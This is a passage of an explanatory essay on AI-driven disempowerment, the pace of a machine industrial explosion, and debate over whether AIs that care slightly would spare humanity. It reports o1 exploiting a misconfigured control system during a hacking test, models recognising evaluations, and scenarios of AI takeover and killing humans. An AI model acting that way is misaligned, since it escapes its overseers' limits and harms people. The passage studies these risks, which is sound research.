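Neglect did not kill most of the population in any of these countries. Equatorial Guinea is close to the worst case among them, and child deaths there still fell by more than half. But oil wells take up little land, so poor people in an oil state can often keep growing food. If machines took up the farmland, neglect would be far more dangerous.

### When a few people give the orders

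Even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, most people could still lose their leverage, and obedient AI might even speed this up. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. With a machine army that never refuses, they would need only a handful of people to command it. Drago and Laine think such an army, together with access rights written into software, would concentrate control over armed force. They are unsure whether coups would become easier, since the same tools could protect whoever already holds power.

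Developers could train military AIs to reject unlawful orders, as a good officer would. That would restore part of the check that human soldiers provided on their leaders, but only if no leader could secretly retrain the AIs.

Companies might gain the same kind of independence. If a few AI developers sell the labour that every other firm relies on, they can take a share of nearly all economic activity. Drago and Laine call these developers the new rentiers and expect the best outcome to resemble a richer, more unequal and almost static version of Norway, in which a family owes its standing to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. In a worse outcome, a permanent aristocracy of AI owners answers to nobody.

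They also doubt that politics would correct this, relying on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. That history is little evidence about whether people would survive. Keeping everyone alive would barely narrow the gap between rich and poor, and after decades of fast growth it would probably cost a small share of output. A few owners with ordinary human sympathies could pay for it.

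Governments and companies would have to want to support people, though, including foreigners. Most people live in countries without leading AI companies, and governments rarely extend welfare payments to non-citizens abroad. Drago and Laine fear something like a worldwide caste system based on country of birth. They also point out that a state that taxes its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind one that doesn't. This pressure would be strongest in the early years, when keeping people alive takes the largest share of output.

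### Would property rights hold?

Someone who lives on income from shares or land needs a government, or something like one, to keep recognising them as the owner. It plausibly would, because AIs and their human owners would trade with one another and need secure contracts. If courts let somebody seize a pensioner's shares, large owners would worry that theirs could be next. Small holdings would also hardly be worth seizing once the economy had grown many times over.

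Property rights protect ordinary people only while the law treats them like everyone else, and governments have often made exceptions. Settlers in North America respected one another's property while taking land that treaties had guaranteed to Indigenous nations. In 2018 work that Kulveit and colleagues cite, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a future in which AI makes necessities unaffordable and leaves people too weak to preserve their property rights. According to Drago and Laine, states provide reliable courts, among other things, because productive citizens repay the cost.

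Owners could also lose their property without anyone openly seizing it. If AIs write laws that no person can understand, owners will need an AI to tell them what they own and whether a fee they paid was lawful. They won't be able to check its answer, and rivals with better AIs could take a little more from them every year.

People who agree that ownership would survive still disagree about what it would do for owners. Drago and Laine think that whoever holds a lot of capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage, because they can then pay for any skill. Millidge, whom Kulveit's group also cite, thinks capital won't keep its owners in power when technology changes fast. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This precedent is fairly comforting for somebody who only wants to survive, because the landowners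 lost their dominance but not their lives, though people like them still helped to run the state they lived in.

### Could people act in time?

One objection to the argument from lost leverage is that people could do a lot before they lost it. People who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power. In a gradual takeoff, they would have years to use it, with much better advice than any government has now. AI could forecast where present policies lead, find ones that work and help rivals negotiate. If AI assistants were well aligned, billions of them would warn their users that something was going wrong. Voters could then secure a lasting share of AI companies, or a constitutional right to a dividend, while politicians still needed them.

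Part of the reply is that a warning doesn't solve a coordination problem. Governments have known about climate change for decades, and each still has reasons to let others cut emissions first. An honest assistant might tell a company director that automation is bad for humanity and that her firm will fail unless it automates before its competitors do. Both statements could be true, but on her own she can act only on the second. Countries are in the same position. If some gave up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose citizens had the least influence.

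People may feel richer for years while their influence shrinks, and in some economic models wages rise before they collapse. Voters could therefore see little need for drastic action while they still have the most power to demand it.

These replies show that good advice might not be enough, but not that coordination would fail. AI might well make agreements easier to reach and check. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates, better bargaining tools and limits on AI ownership of assets among the possible remedies, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

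In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI-based tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their own values. In the clearest cases, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

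Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severely distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, which would be about 1,150 in the whole sample, and severely distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. According to The Decoder's *Daddy master guru*, the conversations came from one week in December 2025, and Anthropic describes the vast majority of personal advice as productive and empowering.

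In conversations that users had given feedback on, the share with moderate or severe potential for these harms seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model, a program that scores answers during training, sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, although its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones. A company that trains its assistants on users' approval could therefore make them worse at telling people what they don't want to hear.

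This is far from evidence that people are losing control of society. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what users did afterwards. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, whose product they were studying, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their sample covers private users, while the argument about institutions is mainly about companies and ministries. The study does suggest how private use might affect institutions, since people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If such teams win business while their members' values stop influencing the work, important decisions could gradually move away from what anyone wants, even with a person officially in charge of each one.

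Jedlička instead objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment are too vague about its mechanisms. People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. Fear of disempowerment might therefore provoke resistance that prevents it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may help them organise, and American screenwriters went on strike for protection against AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, so disempowerment might not be global. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly.

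Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this, since they expect states with advanced AI to predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička thinks they treat this too briefly, and he is right that they mostly assume it works. But his own historical examples are mixed. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines from 1830, but he concedes that such revolts often had only a brief direct impact. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Events could, he grants, follow the gradual path for a long time before anyone revolts, and by then people might have lost the means to win.

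### From neglect to extinction

So far the argument leads more directly to poverty and powerlessness than to death. Kulveit and colleagues argue only briefly that people need substantial resources to live, so those who can no longer command any might not survive. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a more physical route to death, which he calls industrial dehumanization and gives about even odds. In his account, automated industries become able to sustain one another without human workers or customers. As they grow, they kill people through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination.

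David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Critch sketched the beginnings of such an economy in 2020. Idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent and efficient. Others follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the first ones with raw materials. Eventually the corporations can expand without trading with people at all, so people have no leverage by refusing to trade. Human bodies tolerate only a narrow range of conditions, and a growing industry that ignores those limits would be dangerous by default. To protect people, the corporations would have to agree among themselves to provide something like welfare and environmental protection, for reasons other than what people produce.

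People would therefore die for different reasons in the two scenarios. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they may be unable to afford food, or an indifferent state may abandon them. In industrial dehumanization, even people with plenty of food could die because the air or water had become unfit for humans. Critch also gives more weight to human intentions. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, some of them willingly, and thinks the process would make that minority richer and more powerful until it died out too. His estimate rests largely on private conversations with AI developers, which are a poor guide to the general public, but even a small group could have great influence if it owned key companies.

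To prevent this, Critch wants humanity to protect industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. Their owners would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and could lobby for it. A critic asked how this protection could last once people had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch agrees that it couldn't, and says people must keep some of that power to avoid extinction. The protection therefore has to be in place before mines, power plants, chip factories and robot makers can supply one another without human help.

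## How soon would machine industry crowd people out?

Arnold's timetable and Critch's route to extinction both require an enormous industry. Anyone can copy AI software in minutes, but the copies need chips and electricity to run, and robots, mines and factories to do anything physical. Machines would have to build all of these, so the timetable depends on how fast an industry without human workers could build more of itself.

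Suppose a region run by robots starts with a million tonnes of machines and buildings and, after repairs, produces another 700,000 tonnes a year. If its owners put everything to work as soon as it is finished, the stock of machines and buildings doubles in about a year. If they use half the output for something else, doubling takes about two years.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that physical output could double roughly every year if AI could do all the remote work people do, which would also let it operate robots. The estimate is based on tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, and it assumes that nobody invents anything else. Output grows much more slowly now because the supply of workers is limited, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

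*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts with the detailed calculation, puts the doubling time at 1.1 years if labour costs nothing, and 1.2 years if the cost of robots and chips is included. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, it is 2.1 years. The doubling time is also 1.2 years if factories run day and night and the calculation allows for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction time. It rises to about 2.2 years if people also consume a plausible share of the output. Earlier estimates by other economists and AI researchers are similar, but they also assume full automation, so they aren't evidence that it will happen.

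Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes few of the machines that make other machines. Power supply would take longest to expand, since it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Under the assumptions that *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats as most plausible, energy production takes four to five years to double. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

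### Where things stand in 2026

No such boom has begun. According to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, world energy use grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, doubling about every 32 years. They estimate that AI accounted for 1.5 percent of electricity use in 2024, apparently counting all data centres, and that its electricity use has recently grown by 15 percent a year. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but their growth rates imply a date closer to 2060. Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, which would benefit if people accepted the paper's conclusion that growth must eventually move off the planet.

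In August 2026, Binder wrote that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI had begun to prove long-unsolved mathematical conjectures. But he added that current systems were not close to doing everything a remote worker can do, and that he had failed to automate his own job. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, so once robots can do the work, price is unlikely to delay their adoption for long.

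*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites, as a check, Epoch AI's estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030, but only if demand surges. The decades in Arnold's forecast therefore start at an unknown date. Binder says nobody knows whether the kind of AI he describes will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

### How much heat the planet can take

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the heat from human energy use at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat now has almost no effect on the global climate.

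If industry kept doubling, that would change. Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and the amount rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so Earth has to warm by about a quarter of 1 percent to shed 1 percent more heat. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (minus 18 °C), so this is a warming of about 0.6 degrees. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, uses this method and then adds a fixed amount for the greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam apply the percentage to the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin and get 0.7 degrees.

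| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Warming before feedbacks | If energy use doubles every 32 years | Every 20 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 60 times | 5.9 | 0.6–0.7 °C | 190 years | 120 years | 12 years |
| 10 percent | 600 times | 9.2 | 6–7 °C | 300 years | 185 years | 18 years |

With the slow start described above and a doubling every two years after that, energy use would reach the first level about 14 years after full automation and the second after about 21.

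The warming figures are probably too low, because melting ice and extra water vapour would add to them. One percent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as greenhouse gases trap now, and those have warmed the planet by more than a degree. Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019), in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, tested smaller amounts in several climate models. Ten times today's waste heat warmed the planet by 0.1 to 0.2 degrees, while the simple formula gives 0.1. Waste heat is also concentrated where the industry is. In *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, the flux over western Europe was about 24 times the global average.

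Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about 6 degrees could make ecosystems collapse worldwide. A rise of about 12 degrees, which would take only one more doubling of energy use after the 10 percent level, could make large parts of the world uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. If energy use doubled every two years, it would take less than seven years for warming to go from a level similar to today's to one that might destroy most ecosystems.

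Researchers who study waste heat usually treat it as a remote problem because they assume ordinary growth. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) finds that, depending on the assumptions, heat either never limits the economy or does so in a few hundred years. Murphy calculates that energy growth of 2.3 percent a year would heat Earth's surface to water's boiling point in just over 400 years, which he takes as proof that such growth must stop long before then. The physics in these papers supports Arnold's timetable only if growth is many times faster than it has ever been.

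How much energy use warms the planet also depends on the source. Coal, oil, gas, nuclear fission and fusion all release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Wind and hydroelectric power add little, because that energy would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels on the ground warm the planet only as far as they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. A perfectly black panel on ground of average reflectivity adds heat equal to about 30 percent of the power it collects. Solar power beamed down from satellites adds its full amount as heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth.

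This makes overheating harder to reach with present technology than the table suggests. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the world's uranium would supply 1,200 terawatts for less than two months in today's reactors. Coal would last longer, but the carbon dioxide from burning it would warm the planet well before the waste heat did. Machines would need fusion, reactors that use uranium far more efficiently, or power from space to get much beyond the 1 percent level. The machine economy in Binder's calculation has none of these, so if it gave up fossil fuels, it would depend mainly on sunlight and would probably run short of land before it overheated the planet.

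### Land and water

Suppose a solar farm yields 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day, night and the seasons. Supplying the 20 terawatts the world uses today would then take 2 million square kilometres. After two doublings of energy use, the solar farms would nearly fill the Sahara, and after three they would cover 16 million square kilometres, about as much as all the world's cropland. With the slow start, the third doubling would be complete around nine years after full automation. Solar farms on all the land on Earth, including Antarctica, would yield about 1,500 terawatts, just over six doublings from today.

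Panels twice as efficient would delay this by only one doubling, and floating panels would add more room. Machines would presumably take the deserts first, where land is cheap and sunny. But they would begin competing with farmers well before the deserts were full, because some of the best sites for power lines, ports and factories are on farmland. Even at only 2.3 percent growth, *Galactic-scale energy* (Murphy, 2011) finds that demand would within centuries exceed everything that solar panels on land could supply.

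Water is a weaker limit on industry. Removing 20 terawatts of waste heat entirely by evaporating fresh water would use about 260 cubic kilometres a year. After four more doublings, it would use about 4,200, roughly as much as people now withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells for all uses. But machines could use seawater, since desalinating a tonne of it takes less than 1 percent of the energy that tonne carries away when it evaporates. Industry would therefore never have to stop for lack of water. People could still run short if factories bought up river water first because it was slightly cheaper.

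### Would growth go that far?

In an economy that served people, there would be a reason to stop growing much earlier. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. If energy use also rose tenfold, the extra warming would be the 0.1 to 0.2 degrees in Steiglechner and colleagues' models. People would find new things to want, but six or nine doublings are easier to explain if somebody is building for a purpose other than meeting human wants.

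Rivalry could keep machine industry growing. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output because those that don't will fall behind. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example in which two countries start out equal, but one reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. Expansionist AI, which prioritizes gaining resources and making copies of itself, would have no natural stopping point.

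Many economists doubt that growth would become so fast. In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied past growth in important parts of the American economy. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', so automation helps growth mainly by moving tasks from workers to machines, which improve faster. They argue that "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly, would restrain an explosion in growth.

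Binder replies that people freed from all other work could do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers, and he expects AI to learn the last tasks by then. If AI didn't learn them, growth would slow after a little over four doublings. If energy use also grew 20-fold, to about 400 terawatts, waste heat would add about 0.2 degrees of warming. So even a small share of tasks that AI couldn't do could prevent the overheating, though perhaps not the competition for land.

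Others think chip factories would be the bottleneck because they take so long to build. One reply in the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is that chips are a small share of the equipment a machine economy needs, so such an economy could compensate for the long build times by building more chip factories at once. This is plausible for an economy already designed to grow, but much less so for the first few years, when only a handful of companies know how to build them.

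Slow adoption matters less over this period, because a delay of five or ten years would postpone the boom without slowing it. Regulation might do more, but Binder thinks a ban on robots would fail, because any country that allowed them would become vastly richer. Governments would give up less under a limit on total energy use, which would still allow several doublings. Power plants on that scale are also hard to hide, but each country would still gain by exceeding its share.

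### Fast minds and slow concrete

The speed that Arnold expects from superintelligence would accelerate some work far more than other work. Suppose a factory takes a year of design, permits and contracts, then a year of construction. If AIs think a thousand times faster than people, the first year shrinks to about nine hours, but construction still takes a year.

Robots could shorten construction too. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. In its fastest scenario, *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that regulation adds no time and that construction matches the fastest times on record. Concrete still has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and new chip plants need time to reduce the share of faulty chips they produce.

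These waits matter more as everything else speeds up. If *a* is the yearly growth rate without any delay and *L* is the delay in years between making a machine and putting it to use, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a*e<sup>−*gL*</sup>. With a six-month delay, an economy that would otherwise double in a year takes 1.3 years. If better technology made that economy's machines a hundred times as productive, the same delay would make it double in seven weeks instead of four days.

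Seven weeks is still extraordinarily fast, so it matters more how much fast-thinking AIs could improve the machines. According to the same part of the series, existing and older production methods, chosen to suit cheap robots, would allow output to double every four to eight months. A reader replied with a cruder estimate of five weeks, which relies mainly on making all the machinery five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. At that rate, nine doublings would take less than a year. Nobody has shown that such an industry would work, but superintelligence might find something better, and Binder expects new technology to make his figures out of date within a few doublings.

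Fast thought would change the timetable most for work that requires no physical construction. AIs could rewrite software, trade, negotiate and persuade at full speed, and their own aims could change over many generations in a single year. People would also be slow to respond. If diplomats took five years to negotiate a treaty, industry would double two and a half times during the talks, growing to almost six times its original size.

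### Moving industry into space

Machines in space would use sunlight that misses Earth, radiate their heat away from it, and need no farmland. Arnold's scenario, in which Earth is protected, assumes something like this.

Industry would probably not move to space soon enough without a deliberate effort. A space industry that began with 20 megawatts, a millionth of today's energy use, would need 26 doublings to reach 1,200 terawatts. That would take 26 years if it doubled every year and 52 if it doubled every two years. Industry on Earth could launch much more equipment at the start, and starting with 20 gigawatts would save ten doublings. But companies would choose factory sites by comparing their own costs, and the warming from one factory is tiny and affects everyone. They would therefore have little reason to leave Earth until land became expensive or somebody made them pay for heat.

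Once established, space industry would have far more room to grow than industry on Earth. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so industry could double another 31 times after using as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growth from today's 20 terawatts to the Sun's entire output would take about 44 doublings. That is 44 years at one doubling a year and 88 years at one every two years, though the time it takes to move material between planets would probably slow the later stages. Arnold's argument depends on the solar system eventually running out of unclaimed resources, and his outer limit of 80 years is roughly what these growth rates imply. If the machines got that far, letting through the sunlight people need would take a negligible part of their supply.

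## Would AIs that care only slightly about people leave them alive?

Machines that collected most of the Sun's light could let Earth's share through and lose almost no energy, but they would need a reason to do it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt they would have one. Paul Christiano thinks AIs could easily end up caring slightly about people, and that even slight concern would do much to protect them.

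They mostly argue about what happens after an AI takeover. Their claims about what AIs would want, and how much AIs would give up by keeping people alive, also apply to a smooth takeoff, but the assumption that AIs already hold all the power does not.

### An AI that doesn't care either way

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares imagines an AI completely indifferent to people. It would use anything that yields more energy than it takes to collect, including forests, crops and human bodies, even though the Sun holds far more energy than living things do. If it also enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, Earth would freeze. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that people would "die as a side effect".

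Soares also thinks an AI would have a motive to kill people deliberately, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a dangerous rival. He thinks getting rid of people would be easier for an AI than watching them forever. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

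In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky discusses the sunlight that reaches Earth. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and Soares work.) Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres and an area of π*r*<sup>2</sup>. At Earth's distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>. Earth therefore intercepts *r*<sup>2</sup>/4*d*<sup>2</sup> of the light, or about 4.5 ten-billionths.

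An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would give up the share of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he has no reason to. Yudkowsky concludes that superintelligences that don't care about people "will not spare just a little sunlight to keep Earth alive". People also couldn't buy the light unless they could produce more with it than the AIs could.

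As Yudkowsky stresses, this comparison refutes only the idea that people are safe because the solar system is big. Arnault does spend money on things he wants. An AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a big solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts, or seven millionths of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Growing their food takes much more light, but still only part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

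Many AIs might want very little and leave most of the sunlight alone, but Yudkowsky argues that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also cites a hacking test that OpenAI gave its model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer.

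That episode is evidence of persistence at a set task, which is different from wanting to capture the Sun's energy. But in a multipolar world, the argument doesn't depend on every AI being ambitious. Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover argue that if only some AIs want rapid industrial expansion, it will happen unless the others fight them or reach an agreement.

### What people would cost

In the comments on Soares's essay, Christiano complained that Soares hadn't said how much an AI would gain by killing people, and guessed that it would be between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Soares had recalled, without checking, that burning the plants and animals on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. An AI could collect that energy only once, and Christiano calls it a rounding error. He expects sparing people to set an AI back mainly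 by delaying it, because an industry that keeps Earth liveable can't grow at full speed.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes for Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. A delay permanently reduces those resources because the universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach.

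Greenblatt doesn't show how he got this figure, but a rough check supports it. If galaxies become unreachable on a timescale similar to the age of the universe (13.8 billion years), a month's delay would lose about six trillionths of the total, and a year's delay about 70 trillionths.

The share of resources the AIs would give up depends on what they preserve. Leaving Earth's environment intact would take the most, though Greenblatt still estimates less than a billionth. Keeping people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about people might therefore choose shelters or uploads. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would still object on reflection.

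### Would they care a little?

If keeping people alive takes so few resources, almost any preference about them could decide their fate. Christiano thinks minds acquire preferences in a messy way and end up with many that don't fit neatly together. He writes that "there are just a lot of plausible ways to care a little bit" about a civilisation that created you. He could accept a probability of about 50 percent that AIs would care slightly, but not one as low as 10 percent.

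He points out that people spend money on many things that don't benefit them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people would pay more than that to preserve the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. On the same scale, the sunlight that reaches Earth would cost about 45,000 dollars a year, roughly one person's salary, and humanity would surely pay that to keep an alien species alive.

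People are the only example so far of highly intelligent minds, and Christiano estimates that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures. Yudkowsky thinks this kindness came from many accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others through empathy, and that AIs would be very unlikely to repeat them. But Christiano argues that if ten different things each made people a little kinder, kindness isn't a fluke, and other minds probably have their own reasons to be kind.

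He had more trouble with the objection that training an AI differs from human evolution. Evolution made people kind when they weren't very clever, and has had little time to change them since. But developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so if kindness were a disadvantage in training, enough training would eventually remove it.

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about people, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He also doubts that slight concern would be of the right kind. He says he might pay five dollars to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same money could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a mild interest in people might similarly replace them with something it liked better. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other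 than humans?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a parable in which an AI fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets that feel nothing.

Christiano thinks this makes ordinary helpfulness sound much rarer than it is. In his view, someone who tried to help a weaker species and learned that it regarded the help as murder would normally try something else. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random aims would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. The two still disagree greatly about how people would fare, but less about whether any would survive.

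Even AIs with no concern for people might spare them in the hope of a reward. Greenblatt suggests that they could later meet aliens who cared about humanity and would reward its protectors. A stranger version is acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, a distant civilisation might simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their makers, and reward those that behaved kindly. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. Soares accepts that aliens might buy stored copies of human minds, but says one theory of cooperation without contact has always struck him as "mumbojumbo". A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that the aliens would have to care about humans specifically, since otherwise a trillion other happy beings would satisfy them just as well.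 The idea also requires AIs to take such bargains seriously, and relying on it would be reckless.

### What training on human text changes

The book's online material argues that "most possible minds" have no wish to make room for other minds' values. This is less worrying because developers don't pick minds at random. Today's AI systems first learn to imitate human writing, which contains plenty of both kindness and cruelty, and developers then train them to be helpful and harmless. Christiano thinks this is at least as good a reason to expect a little kindness as anything in human evolution.

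Chatbots' everyday behaviour fits his view so far. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations and found that severe distortions of users' beliefs or actions were rare. But an assistant that doesn't care about anyone may still give kind answers because training rewarded them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in tests is even less reassuring.

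Soares worries that an AI's eventual aims could differ from those it was trained to have, and compares this to human evolution. Evolution favoured people who had more children, but people invented contraception, which let them satisfy the desires that used to lead to children without having any. Similarly, an AI might acquire desires that make it helpful while it is weak but have very different effects once it is powerful. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested showed a small mismatch of this sort, sometimes favouring disempowering replies despite its training.

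Neither study observed an AI that could take people's land or energy without consequences. Yudkowsky argues that a person who has never had the chance to rule the world may still want to. Similarly, an AI that is kind to people when it gives up nothing by doing so may not be kind when that means leaving them land or energy it could use.

Training on human text probably makes complete indifference to people less likely, because people are so prominent in the data that AIs may well end up with preferences about them. Greenblatt points out that some of these preferences could be dangerous, such as a wish to rewire everyone's brain to be highly approving. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive. The same reasoning would count against a lasting fondness for them.

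Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from concern or from trade. The reader who doubted the aliens shares many of his intuitions but puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, with only 1 percent for preferences that come from training. Both figures rest largely on intuition because there is so little evidence.

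### The first decades

AIs would give up only a tiny share of everything they might eventually own, including other galaxies, by sparing people. But in the decades that Arnold writes about, most industry may still be on Earth, where people own much of the land, water, mines and ports. Crops cover about a tenth of Earth's land, so leaving farmers their fields would mean giving up about a tenth of the solar power that the land could supply, a far larger share than the half a billionth of the Sun's output that reaches Earth.

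Keeping the climate liveable could require giving up even more for a while. An industry that stopped growing when its waste heat reached 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would be a tenth as large as one that continued to 10 percent. If output doubled every two years, the restrained industry would be almost seven years behind until it could expand in space. Seven years is about half a billionth of the age of the universe, so someone patient who controlled the whole future would hardly notice the loss, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who needed the power that decade.

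Even for AIs that can use resources in space, Earth isn't always a negligible share of what they might want. It contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. In *Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs*, Arnold describes an example from the novel *Accelerando*. The posthumans leave Earth alone while they take apart the other rocky planets. Then they go to great lengths to move Earth's surface elsewhere so that they can use the core without evicting anyone, but a decade or two later they apologetically consume the rest.

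A small share of income would also be worth little at first. Keeping everyone at the extreme poverty line would take about 4.5 percent of today's world output. If AIs ran the whole economy and spent a billionth of its present output on people, all of humanity would share about $200,000 a year. The table shows how much output would have to grow before AIs with different degrees of concern for people would cover everyone's subsistence, assuming necessities stayed at today's prices and people had no other income.

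| Share of output spent on people | Growth needed | Doublings | Years if output doubles every year | Years if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | 45 times | 5.5 | 5–6 | 11 |
| A millionth | 45,000 times | 15.5 | 15–16 | 31 |
| A billionth | 45 million times | 25.4 | 25–26 | 51 |

An AI that cared a billionth as much about people as about everything else might therefore let them starve for decades, until its income had grown enough to support them. It could avoid this by spending more in the early years and treating the expense as a tiny loss from its eventual wealth. Greenblatt assumes that AIs would think this way.

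Until then, people would depend on keeping what they already own. They would still have some power, since governments, armies and courts wouldn't vanish at once, and AIs might lose less by bargaining than by fighting. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers it likely that people would survive without being in control if AIs value human welfare even slightly. It places the danger of extinction in the transitional period, before AIs have enough infrastructure that keeping people alive would take few of their resources.

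### Impatience, races and neglect

Greenblatt recognises that slight concern would sometimes not be enough, for example if an AI strongly prefers to have things soon. If an AI discounted the future at 5 percent a year, as a human investor might, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by about 0.4 percent. That loss is over four million times as large as a billionth of the total, so a very slight concern for people wouldn't outweigh it.

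Greenblatt finds it somewhat reassuring that an impatient AI would gain less from a slow takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This is less reassuring in a smooth takeoff, because impatient AIs could build the next power plant sooner without having to seize power first.

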